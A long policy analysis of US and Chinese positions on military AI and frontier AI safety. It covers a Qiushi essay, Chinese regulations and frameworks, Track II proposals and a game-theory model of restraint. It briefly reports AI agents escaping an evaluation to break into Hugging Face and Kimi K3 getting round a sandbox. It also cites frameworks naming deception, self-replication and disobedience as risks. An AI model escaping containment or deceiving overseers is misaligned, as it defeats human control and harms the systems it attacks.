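China's working paper, which its diplomats wrote for a negotiation, is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Few generals would want such a weapon, since they could neither aim it nor call it off. On this reading, a drone that picks and kills its own targets would be acceptable if it had a working recall button. However, Zhang Jun's demand at the Security Council in 2023 that autonomous machine killing should not occur would cover that drone.

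The United States has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons and argued that the existing laws of war are enough. In 2023 it instead promoted a voluntary Political Declaration on military AI, which China did not join. American officials speak of human "judgment" and avoid the word "control". This wording is also permissive, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding in advance where and when to release a weapon that then operates on its own.

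The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced non-binding documents. The United States and China both endorsed the "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. Neither country signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, though 35 of the 85 countries present did.

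The United States has also turned against UN resolutions on military AI. In 2023 it supported a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In 2025, under Trump, it voted against a follow-up resolution. That year it also voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, as did Russia, Britain and France. China did not vote against it. A government can accept the Lima principle that people must decide on nuclear use and still object to a UN text about the whole command system, but the vote suggests that Washington does not want the principle extended.

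By July 2026, progress on international rules for military AI had stalled. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute wanted the United States and China to hold a pragmatic dialogue on AI in war. Chinese envoys regularly call the UN the main channel for governing AI, but by then it had produced little on weapons beyond principles.

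### What the Brookings paper proposes

More precise proposals have come from outside government. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between experts and former officials that inform governments without binding them. According to Brookings (2025), its participants agreed before Biden and Xi did that people should control nuclear launch decisions. This shows that an idea from these talks can reach the leaders, though it does not prove that the experts caused the agreement.

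Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. It was written by two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, each from a national perspective. Baptista and Chen summarise their proposals.

Sisson thinks only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim could not tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

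Jiang asks for more:

- Red lines that stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems.
- Protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.
- A shared definition of "meaningful human control".
- A dedicated hotline between the two militaries for AI incidents.

The red lines would limit conduct and would be stronger than anything the two governments have agreed to, but they would still allow a person to order a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. A president whose command systems failed during a crisis would hardly feel safer knowing that a person had ordered the attack. A ban on all such attacks would protect these systems better. It would also take away an option that both militaries may want to keep, which is probably why the proposed red lines are narrower.

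Automatic defence is a harder case for both Jiang and Sisson. In Jiang's scenario, a defensive AI responds to suspicious activity on its own, and an opponent mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Sisson's rule covers starting an attack, so governments would have to decide whether a counter-measure that damages the other side's computers counts as one. If it does, defenders would have to wait for a person to approve it. If it does not, two defensive systems could fight each other without either side having started an attack.

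Experts have worked on the vocabulary for years, although the shared definition looks like the easiest item on Jiang's list. The American team's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, from Brookings, explains that the two sides wrote separate glossaries in parallel so that each could see what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had no agreed glossary and that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control". In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang says that researchers still need to study real military systems to learn what such control looks like.

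The delay matters because both countries could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, as Jiang fears. That could already be happening with Bessent's phrase "major military actions", if an American officer takes "major" to mean the start of a war and a Chinese officer takes it to mean any use of force near Taiwan.

Sun would widen the nuclear principle instead. He suggests that the two countries persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then extend it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France made their own pledge in 2022, so the main task is persuading Russia. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks, because neither country will reveal much about its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) instead gives priority to security agreements that would turn the broad principle into "operational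 safeguards". Judging by the ten-minute case, the Association is right, because a principle that covers only the last step cannot improve the earlier ones.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. China's Foreign Ministry could take them up through its arms control department, which handles AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides responsibility for AI among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

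Jiang's hotline would be separate from the AI incident channel the two governments agreed on later that month, and it would have to work much faster than Chinese officials usually do. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans in a crisis until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

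## The Party journal's warning and China's conduct at home

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published its essay warning of a threat to human survival. The essay, titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), is signed Qing Yuan (青原). Eleven days later the journal's website republished the first of the essay's three parts as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, with the warning word for word. Whoever chose the extract was evidently still comfortable with the warning after the summit. The web version reads more starkly than the original because it omits Qing Yuan's complaints about foreign export controls and all of the remedies.

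Qing Yuan is probably a pen name. The journal gives no post or institution for the author, and Party bodies often publish under invented names. Wen-Hsuan Tsai, a political scientist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, explains in *中共內部的政治暗碼* ("Political ciphers inside the Chinese Communist Party") that their writing groups usually sign with a pun on the institution's name. The Party's Organisation Department, for example, signs as Zhong Zuwen (仲祖文), short for "Central Organisation Department writing group". "Qing Yuan" does not identify an institution as clearly, so the author could be a ministry, the journal's own staff or a single scholar.

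That uncertainty limits how much the essay can prove. *Qiushi* is the journal of the Party's Central Committee, and its editors are unlikely to let a line about human survival through by accident. But an essay under a pen name ranks well below an article by Xi. Qing Yuan calls Xi's July speech the fundamental guide to the subject and quotes it at length. None of the quoted passages mentions human survival, so the author went further than Xi did in those passages.

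### What the warning claims

Qing Yuan starts with more ordinary dangers: faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, and military software that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then says that, more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象), and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect, and major risks to human survival might even appear. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI becomes good enough to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one come faster.

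Qing Yuan presents the first claim as a fact and the second as a possibility, but gives no evidence for either. Qing Yuan does not mention the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which would have been an obvious example.

Translators disagree about the key phrase. Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs. The more usual term for the intelligence explosion hypothesis is 智能爆炸, which Yu Huashen (2026) uses in a column on the website Sina, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential risk and frontier AI research"), about AI that automates its own development. On the looser reading, Qing Yuan may have meant only a surge in what AI can do. But elsewhere in the essay Qing Yuan describes something close to the same hypothesis, advanced agents that keep evolving on their own and that traditional tests cannot assess. The essay's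 words about survival are also the same on either reading.

### How new it was

Matt Sheehan's judgement that this was the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet depends partly on the outlet's authority, because Chinese publications had raised the idea before. An earlier commentary in China Daily warned that a superintelligence with goals even slightly at odds with human values could have catastrophic consequences. In January 2026 *People's Daily* printed a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, between one of its commentators and Yi Zeng, the scientist who had spoken of extinction at the Security Council. The phrase about survival also had a precedent on a government website. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an expert commentary published by China's internet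 regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said that official safety guidance was meant to guard against loss of control that threatened human survival and development.

So Sheehan is right about the step up in rank, but the essay did not introduce a new idea to Chinese officials.

Other observers doubt that survival is Beijing's main worry. Two months before the essay, Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that China's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. Her evidence was a 13 September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen put social stability first, listing deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", then cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data. He did not mention extinction. China had also just dismissed talk from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering".

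Qing Yuan's essay weakens Thorbecke's case a little, since a Party journal has now used the kind of language she found missing. But Chen runs a powerful security ministry and put his name to his article. If he and Qing Yuan disagree about priorities, Chen's are the better guide to what Chinese companies will have to do. They may not disagree much, because Qing Yuan also begins with deepfakes.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, raised a more basic objection in 2025. It criticised a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging, and argued that the two differ fundamentally. It discussed Sheehan's work as part of this criticism. The objection is hard to apply to the sentence about survival, which would mean much the same in Washington, but it applies better to the rules China enforces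 at home.

### Remedies that start with the weather

Qing Yuan's criticism of global governance is sharper than the proposals that follow it. The author writes that international rules take years to negotiate, while AI changes daily. Countries also have different rules on when to report and disclose software flaws. According to the essay, a single flaw in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and the conflicting rules delayed the response.

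Qing Yuan asks governments to develop and share tools for spotting risks, tracing flaws and detecting deepfakes, and to build AI into monitoring and emergency response, but does not propose common reporting rules. In Qing Yuan's view, governance should be flexible, leave companies reasonable room to experiment, and respect each country's right to choose its own model. Qing Yuan also asks for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, which sounds like arms control, but does not say where any of them should be.

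In the fourth group of proposals, Qing Yuan says that because the great powers distrust each other, they should begin with subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through projects with visible results.

Starting with easy subjects fits badly with the warning, though there is a good case for it when trust is low. If an intelligence explosion is possible and frontier models are already evading their constraints, several years of joint flood forecasting could use up the time in which a limit would have been useful. The author complains that governance is too slow, then recommends a slow route. jacquesthibs notes that the essay does not call for slowing AI development. The author argues that innovation and risk control should advance together.

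### The rules that cost something

Chinese developers face costly rules, in some respects more than American developers do. Regulators wrote most of these rules to control what AI tells the public.

| Measure | What a developer must do | Force | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before launching many public services | Binding | Testing, delay, possible refusal |
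| Labelling rules, 2025 | Mark AI-generated content | Binding | Engineering work |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Improve the ability to detect, block and reverse improper actions | Joint guidelines from regulators | Engineering work, depending on enforcement |
| TC260's Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nothing compulsory; it recommends safeguards | Voluntary | Only what the company chooses to spend |
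| Planning agency's announcement, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Stated plan | None yet |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Nothing | None | None |

The 2023 measures apply to services that can influence public opinion, which covers most popular chatbots. TC260, the standards committee, published requirements for the assessment in 2024. They require a company to keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and to show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of them. Content that threatens the political system is first on the list of risks. Failing can delay a company by months. But a model could pass perfectly and still resist being shut down, because the test questions concern what it tells users.

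The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, before the company had sold them to customers. If the same thing had happened in a Beijing laboratory, China's main rules on generative AI would not have required an assessment beforehand. Other laws, such as those on hacking, might have applied afterward.

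The guidelines on agents, which the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued in May 2026, come closer to the problem. They cover systems that act with much more independence than a chatbot. According to AsiaOne, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned training data and software vulnerabilities, and say that users should keep the final decision over an agent's autonomous actions. Developers have to spend money on the ability to catch and undo an agent's mistakes, but they may still build agents as powerful as they like.

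### What TC260 says about loss of control

TC260 has described the danger more directly in each of the last three years. Its first safety framework, in September 2024, said one could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

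TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger as current. The committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control. According to MIRI, the committee also lists deception and "autonomous disobedience" among the risks of the models themselves. TC260 published this account two months before Qing Yuan's, and it is more specific.

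In the same document's opening principle, on promoting AI innovation, TC260 calls development the "first priority" (第一要务) and describes preventing safety risks as the starting point and the goal of its work. These phrases can be read as compatible, as Chinese officials read them, but the wording suggests that development takes priority when the two conflict, such as when a developer must choose between releasing a model in June and testing it until September.

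The framework is not legally binding. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, to promote consensus and improve the ability to respond to risks. It contains separate guidance for AI developers, deployers, operators and users, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

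The framework still matters because TC260's advice can gain regulatory force. The committee issued its 2024 requirements for generative AI as a technical document, officials used them when deciding whether to register a service, and a national standard followed in 2025. If regulators did the same with the framework's passages on shutdown resistance or self-improvement, China would have a testable safety rule for frontier models, a much bigger change than a second essay in *Qiushi*.

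AsiaOne reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside bodies and researchers auditing open models. Because the third-party assessments are optional, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to commission them. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports.

### An institute without inspectors

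The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yi Zeng, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. A few months after the founding, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI. The association describes AI governance as vital to humanity's future.

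The association is a network of existing universities and research institutes, which leading Chinese AI scientists and policy scholars set up themselves, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest of the Carnegie Endowment explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). It gives Chinese scientists a common voice abroad and a way to advise officials at home, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

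In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got round a sandbox during testing at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model under test from reaching anything else. A Chinese inspector would want to know about this behaviour, and AsiaOne cites the case as a sign that Chinese models, like American ones, could evade controls on what they can reach and do. This one test does not establish that Kimi K3 would escape from a well-run data centre, but TC260 took up the same kind of behaviour in Framework 3.0 in September.

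### A law in preparation

Broader legislation may follow. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into such legislation. On 3 November the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" on the news site ifeng.

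The promising part of the announcement is the phrase "whole life cycle". Standards that began with training would cover the stage that the 2023 measures leave out, and could apply to a model that never goes on sale. The announcement also brings domestic policy closer to what China has been telling others to do, since Zhang Jun asked for lifelong testing at the Security Council in 2023. It does not yet require anything of developers, because the agency has only said that standards are coming. The important choices are what the standards will measure and whether a company that fails them must stop.

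China may take some time to pass an AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. Officials had evidently decided that narrower rules would be enough, at least while the industry was growing.

### What developers publish

When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a major model, it usually publishes a long report on the model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The practice is voluntary in many respects and the reports have faults, but outsiders can use them to compare one model with the next.

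Chinese developers have taken some steps in that direction. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that covered red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published tests of Chinese and foreign models for cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. It found that some models needed stronger safeguards but none had crossed its red lines. This work is serious and close to Western practice, but it came from a public laboratory rather than the companies whose models most people use.

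The companies themselves looked weaker at that time. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its safety index of July 2025. This was partly because the index rewards voluntary policies, while Chinese companies rely more on state regulation. That defence holds for harmful content, which the state regulates in detail, but it is much weaker for biological weapons or loss of control, where the rules are limited.

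By 2026 the leading Chinese companies were publishing benchmark scores that gave plenty of evidence of dangerous abilities. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym's test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, the best result in the world, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou counts this among the achievements of Chinese AI. A safety team would want to know what a criminal could do with the same skill. Zhipu has published the model's full weights, as Moonshot and DeepSeek have done with their best models.

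The release of GLM-5.3 fits awkwardly with Chen Yixin's essay. According to AsiaOne, the minister named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious dangers to the computer systems behind China's essential services. Both companies restrict access to these models, yet by the end of the month anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that had outscored a version of Mythos on that vulnerability test. One benchmark does not show that GLM-5.3 is more dangerous overall, and open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face turned to Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 in July after restricted American models had proved less useful. But if Chen fears AI that finds holes in Chinese networks, it matters little whether the developer is American or Chinese.

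### Spreading AI through the economy

Beijing has been far more specific about AI adoption than about AI safety. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials know how to work towards numerical targets like these. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes Chinese firms as already "arguably ahead on industrial deployment".

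This drive does not by itself contradict the warning in *Qiushi*. A government could put modest, well-tested AI into every factory and still forbid building a model that nobody could stop. Safety rules can also help adoption, because a hospital is more likely to buy an agent if it can undo the agent's mistakes. But the same policy puts agents in many more places where a failure would do damage. TC260 makes the related point in Framework 3.0 that AI's closer connection to the physical world lets cyber risks spread into it.

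Self-improvement is a better test of the warning, since TC260 has named it and Chinese companies want it. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. TC260's request for "attention and vigilance" doesn't require Zhipu to slow down or disclose anything. A cautious regulator could go further without banning the work, starting by making Zhipu report a self-training run in advance, describe how engineers would stop it, and let outsiders check the answer. These requirements would take the company some time and make its work less secret.

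## How far the statements can be taken as a signal of intent

American officials who hear China's warnings about AI risk have to guess whether Beijing would restrain its developers if Washington restrained American ones. The table lists the main statements and what had resulted from each by early December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Risk named | Level of undertaking | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
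| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | UN Security Council | AI running away from people; machines that kill on their own | Declared principle | The Foreign Ministry's Initiative, three months later |
| Foreign Ministry's Initiative, October 2023 | All governments | "Unpredictable" risks in general | Declared principle | WAICO, which has no power to limit models |
| Xi with Biden, November 2024 | The United States | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Declared principle, in both readouts | No shared definition and no checks |
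| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Davos | Reckless competition between countries | Declared principle | No Chinese proposal to limit the competition |
| Xi, July 2026 | Shanghai AI conference | Loss of control; malicious use | Declared principle, with numbered offers of training | AI incident channel agreed; faster AI legislation promised |
| Xie Feng, September 2026 | American magazine readers | An arms race; misuse | Declared principle | Talk of joint guardrails in Shenzhen, mostly from the American side |
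| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Party officials | Human survival | None | No new rule |

All seven statements in the table present AI as a danger that governments must handle together. No speaker or author offers a restraint that China would follow on its own, or names a model that Chinese companies may not build.

The statements differ on where the danger comes from. Zhang attributed it to the technology and Ding to rivalry between countries, while Xie pointed to an American company whose AI agents had escaped. A negotiator would need to know which of these explanations Beijing believes, because mutual limits that might end a race would do little to stop criminals from misusing existing models.

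The starkest warning about runaway AI was printed in *Qiushi* for the Party's own officials. This is some evidence that the fear is real, since Beijing would have little reason to print it there if it only wanted to influence foreigners. But Chen Yixin's September essay, also written for readers at home, emphasized other risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first of the six risks Chen listed was AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security".

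Even if Chinese officials sincerely fear AI, that would not prove that China intends to hold back. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that Beijing sees AI as "closer to electricity or the automobile" and "ultimately manageable through regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. An official who thinks this way can sincerely warn about loss of control and still conclude that good domestic rules will be enough. Tse added that recent incidents and the growing automation of AI research had made the subject a higher priority for Beijing.

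### An opening that Washington should test

MIRI bases its argument on the consistency of the statements. It traces China's willingness to engage on AI governance back to at least 2017, and lists a president, a premier, a vice premier and an ambassador who all voiced similar concerns. The memo gives Washington no explicit advice, but MIRI campaigns for international limits and probably collected the statements because it wants someone to act on them.

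The scholar Xiao Qian is more specific. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, asked the two countries to do four things:

- expand expert dialogue on frontier risks
- strengthen communication about major AI incidents
- support joint discussion of safety testing
- explore confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability

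Four months later the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, and in November Bessent said he expected them to share testing practices. Xiao, a Chinese scholar, was therefore right about what was possible on at least one point, when many Americans assumed that nothing was possible. This does not show that Beijing was following Xiao's list, because the suggestions were common among experts.

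Xiao also reports from inside the Track II talks that Chinese and American experts have discussed loss of control, AI-enabled cyber threats and biological risks, and have often shared the same worries. The argument for acting on these shared worries is that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

Washington would lose little by testing the opening, even if the Chinese statements are insincere. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue for safety talks out of self-interest, because the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sets a modest standard for success, which is that each side learns enough about what the other fears, and what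 it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent stance. He writes in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that China's position may change as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got round a sandbox in a British test in August, may be an early example of such evidence.

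The argument's weakness is that agreeing to talk is easy, and the opening has so far produced only talk. Even Chinese advocates of cooperation have been pessimistic about going further. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told a panel in Paris in February 2025 that China and the United States could always "find a way to control the machine" if they worked together. According to Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, she also said that, realistically, many people were not optimistic that they would.

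### A bid to slow the leader and loosen chip controls

Sceptics ask who would gain if Washington took the Chinese statements at face value. The United States leads in AI largely because it has more compute. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes that lead to American and allied innovation and to export controls, and warns that Chinese laboratories' models are "not far behind" in intelligence. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

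If that is right, a Chinese government that only wanted to catch up would say much of what Chinese officials say now. It would praise joint restraint, which limits the leading country most, and complain about the export controls that slow China down. Xi did both in the same part of his July speech.

Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a similar strategy in China's overall approach to the United States. In the think tank's *Media Briefing* (2026) on the September summit, he said Xi wanted to keep relations stable for the rest of Trump's term, use the time better than the Americans did, and perhaps reach "escape velocity" in leverage over them. A long and friendly AI dialogue would suit such a plan, though Doshi was not talking about the AI statements in particular. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applies the same suspicion directly to an AI slowdown.

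The sceptics have good evidence that Chinese statements on AI safety are partly aimed at US chip controls. Chinese officials raise technological barriers nearly every time they raise safety, and they clearly want Washington to drop its controls. The evidence is weaker for the sceptics' other claim, that China talks about safety to hold back American AI development. Chinese envoys have not asked American companies to slow down, and Beijing was scornful when the heads of three American companies proposed doing so in September. If that were Beijing's main aim, it could have welcomed the proposal and waited for the companies to slow down.

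In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that both sides of the American debate want to contain China and preserve American dominance. These experts think a slowdown would protect the American lead, whereas Leavy thinks it would help China. Each could be right about a different slowdown, since who benefits depends largely on whether the chip controls stay in place.

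### Rules, with an equal hand in writing them

Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, offers a third interpretation, that Beijing wants "an equal seat at the AI standards-setting table". On this view, Chinese officials mean what they say about danger and unfair barriers, and will reject even a sensible rule if Washington drafts it alone.

Xi's own framing supports Lim. His July speech was titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Chen made the same complaint from the security side, warning in his September essay that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to impose controls and "monopolise" industry standards. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar,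 told AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technology, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

This reading explains both what China accepts and what it refuses. China agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and to the incident channel, which both apply equally to the two countries. It did not join the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States promoted in 2023. The pattern isn't perfect, because China also declined to endorse the later military AI summit texts, which were not American documents.

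An "equal hand" could mean an equal say in drafting a limit, which Washington could grant without giving up its lead. It could also mean that China will refuse any limit until it has caught up, which would make the third reading hard to tell from the second. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) lean towards this stricter meaning in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

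On the evidence so far, Lim's interpretation is the most convincing of the three. It explains both the warnings and the complaints without assuming that either is a pretext for the other. It also gives a practical reason to follow Xiao's advice, because only an offer of equal limits would show which kind of equality Beijing wants.

### Guo Jiakun's answer to Dario Amodei

The argument that began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, came close to testing how far the Chinese government's statements signal intent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

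Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

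Amodei presented his plan for coordinated pacing in terms that would trouble a reader in Beijing. He wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wanted to keep the chip controls, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. The timing was also bad. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

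*Global Times* replied on Sunday in an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about it. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, and that all parties should jointly promote "open and inclusive development".

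Many observers, including Singer, took Guo's remarks as a refusal to slow AI development, and Rao (2026) was headlined *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. However, Guo did not mention pace in the remarks that Xinhua and ABC News quoted. He criticised Amodei's framing of the issue and left open whether China would slow down under a different plan. The next day he again called for safeguards to stop AI getting out of control.

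Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research group, pointed to Beijing's difficulty with the chip controls. If Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

But Guo did not welcome Amodei's statement that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. A spokesperson who wanted to explore a joint slowdown could have done so while rejecting the chip clauses. Two weeks later, Xie Feng used the word "brakes", but he did not take up Amodei's proposal in the remarks *Newsweek* quoted.

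Neither side had changed its position much by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the incident channel and again asked Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He ruled out stopping or pausing development altogether, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that before the Washington summit Trump said he would discuss AI with Xi but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too. Chinese officials do not appear to have confirmed this. If Trump was right, the talk of brakes that followed mostly did not reflect an intent to act.

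### When words alone can help

A simple game shows what a warning or a promise can do. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain frontier AI or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
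| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain. Racing alone scores 3, because the country that races gains an advantage but risks losing control of what it builds. Restraining alone scores 0, the worst result, because the country accepts the disadvantages of holding back and the other side's AI may still escape control. This is a crude version of the problem described in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), which explains to general readers why a one-sided slowdown fails.

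Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to the other showing restraint. The expected value of restraint is then 4*p*, and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

In this game, two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing. If each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will show restraint, each expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so both race. If a believable speech by Xi raised Washington's estimate to 70 per cent, and a believable American speech raised Beijing's estimate as much, each would expect more from restraint than from racing.

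If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint at every possible value of *p*. A government then does better by racing even if it is certain the other will show restraint, so no assurance can change its decision. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each have reason not to.

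Much depends on how valuable the two governments think winning an AI race would be. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he thinks it would be very valuable. A leader who believed that an uncontrolled AI would harm the country that built it, along with everyone else, would see much less value in winning.

The *Qiushi* essay may be useful as evidence of how much the Party thinks it would gain from an AI race, though it contains no promises. If Party leaders believe that AI could threaten human survival, they have less to gain from racing, and an agreement becomes easier. But one essay under a pen name cannot establish that they believe this.

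Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development if China refuses a mutual deal. In the second game, a threat that cut the payoff for racing alone by 2 points would bring it back down to 3, and assurances could work again. But Chinese officials already see American safety proposals as containment, and such a threat would seem to confirm that view.

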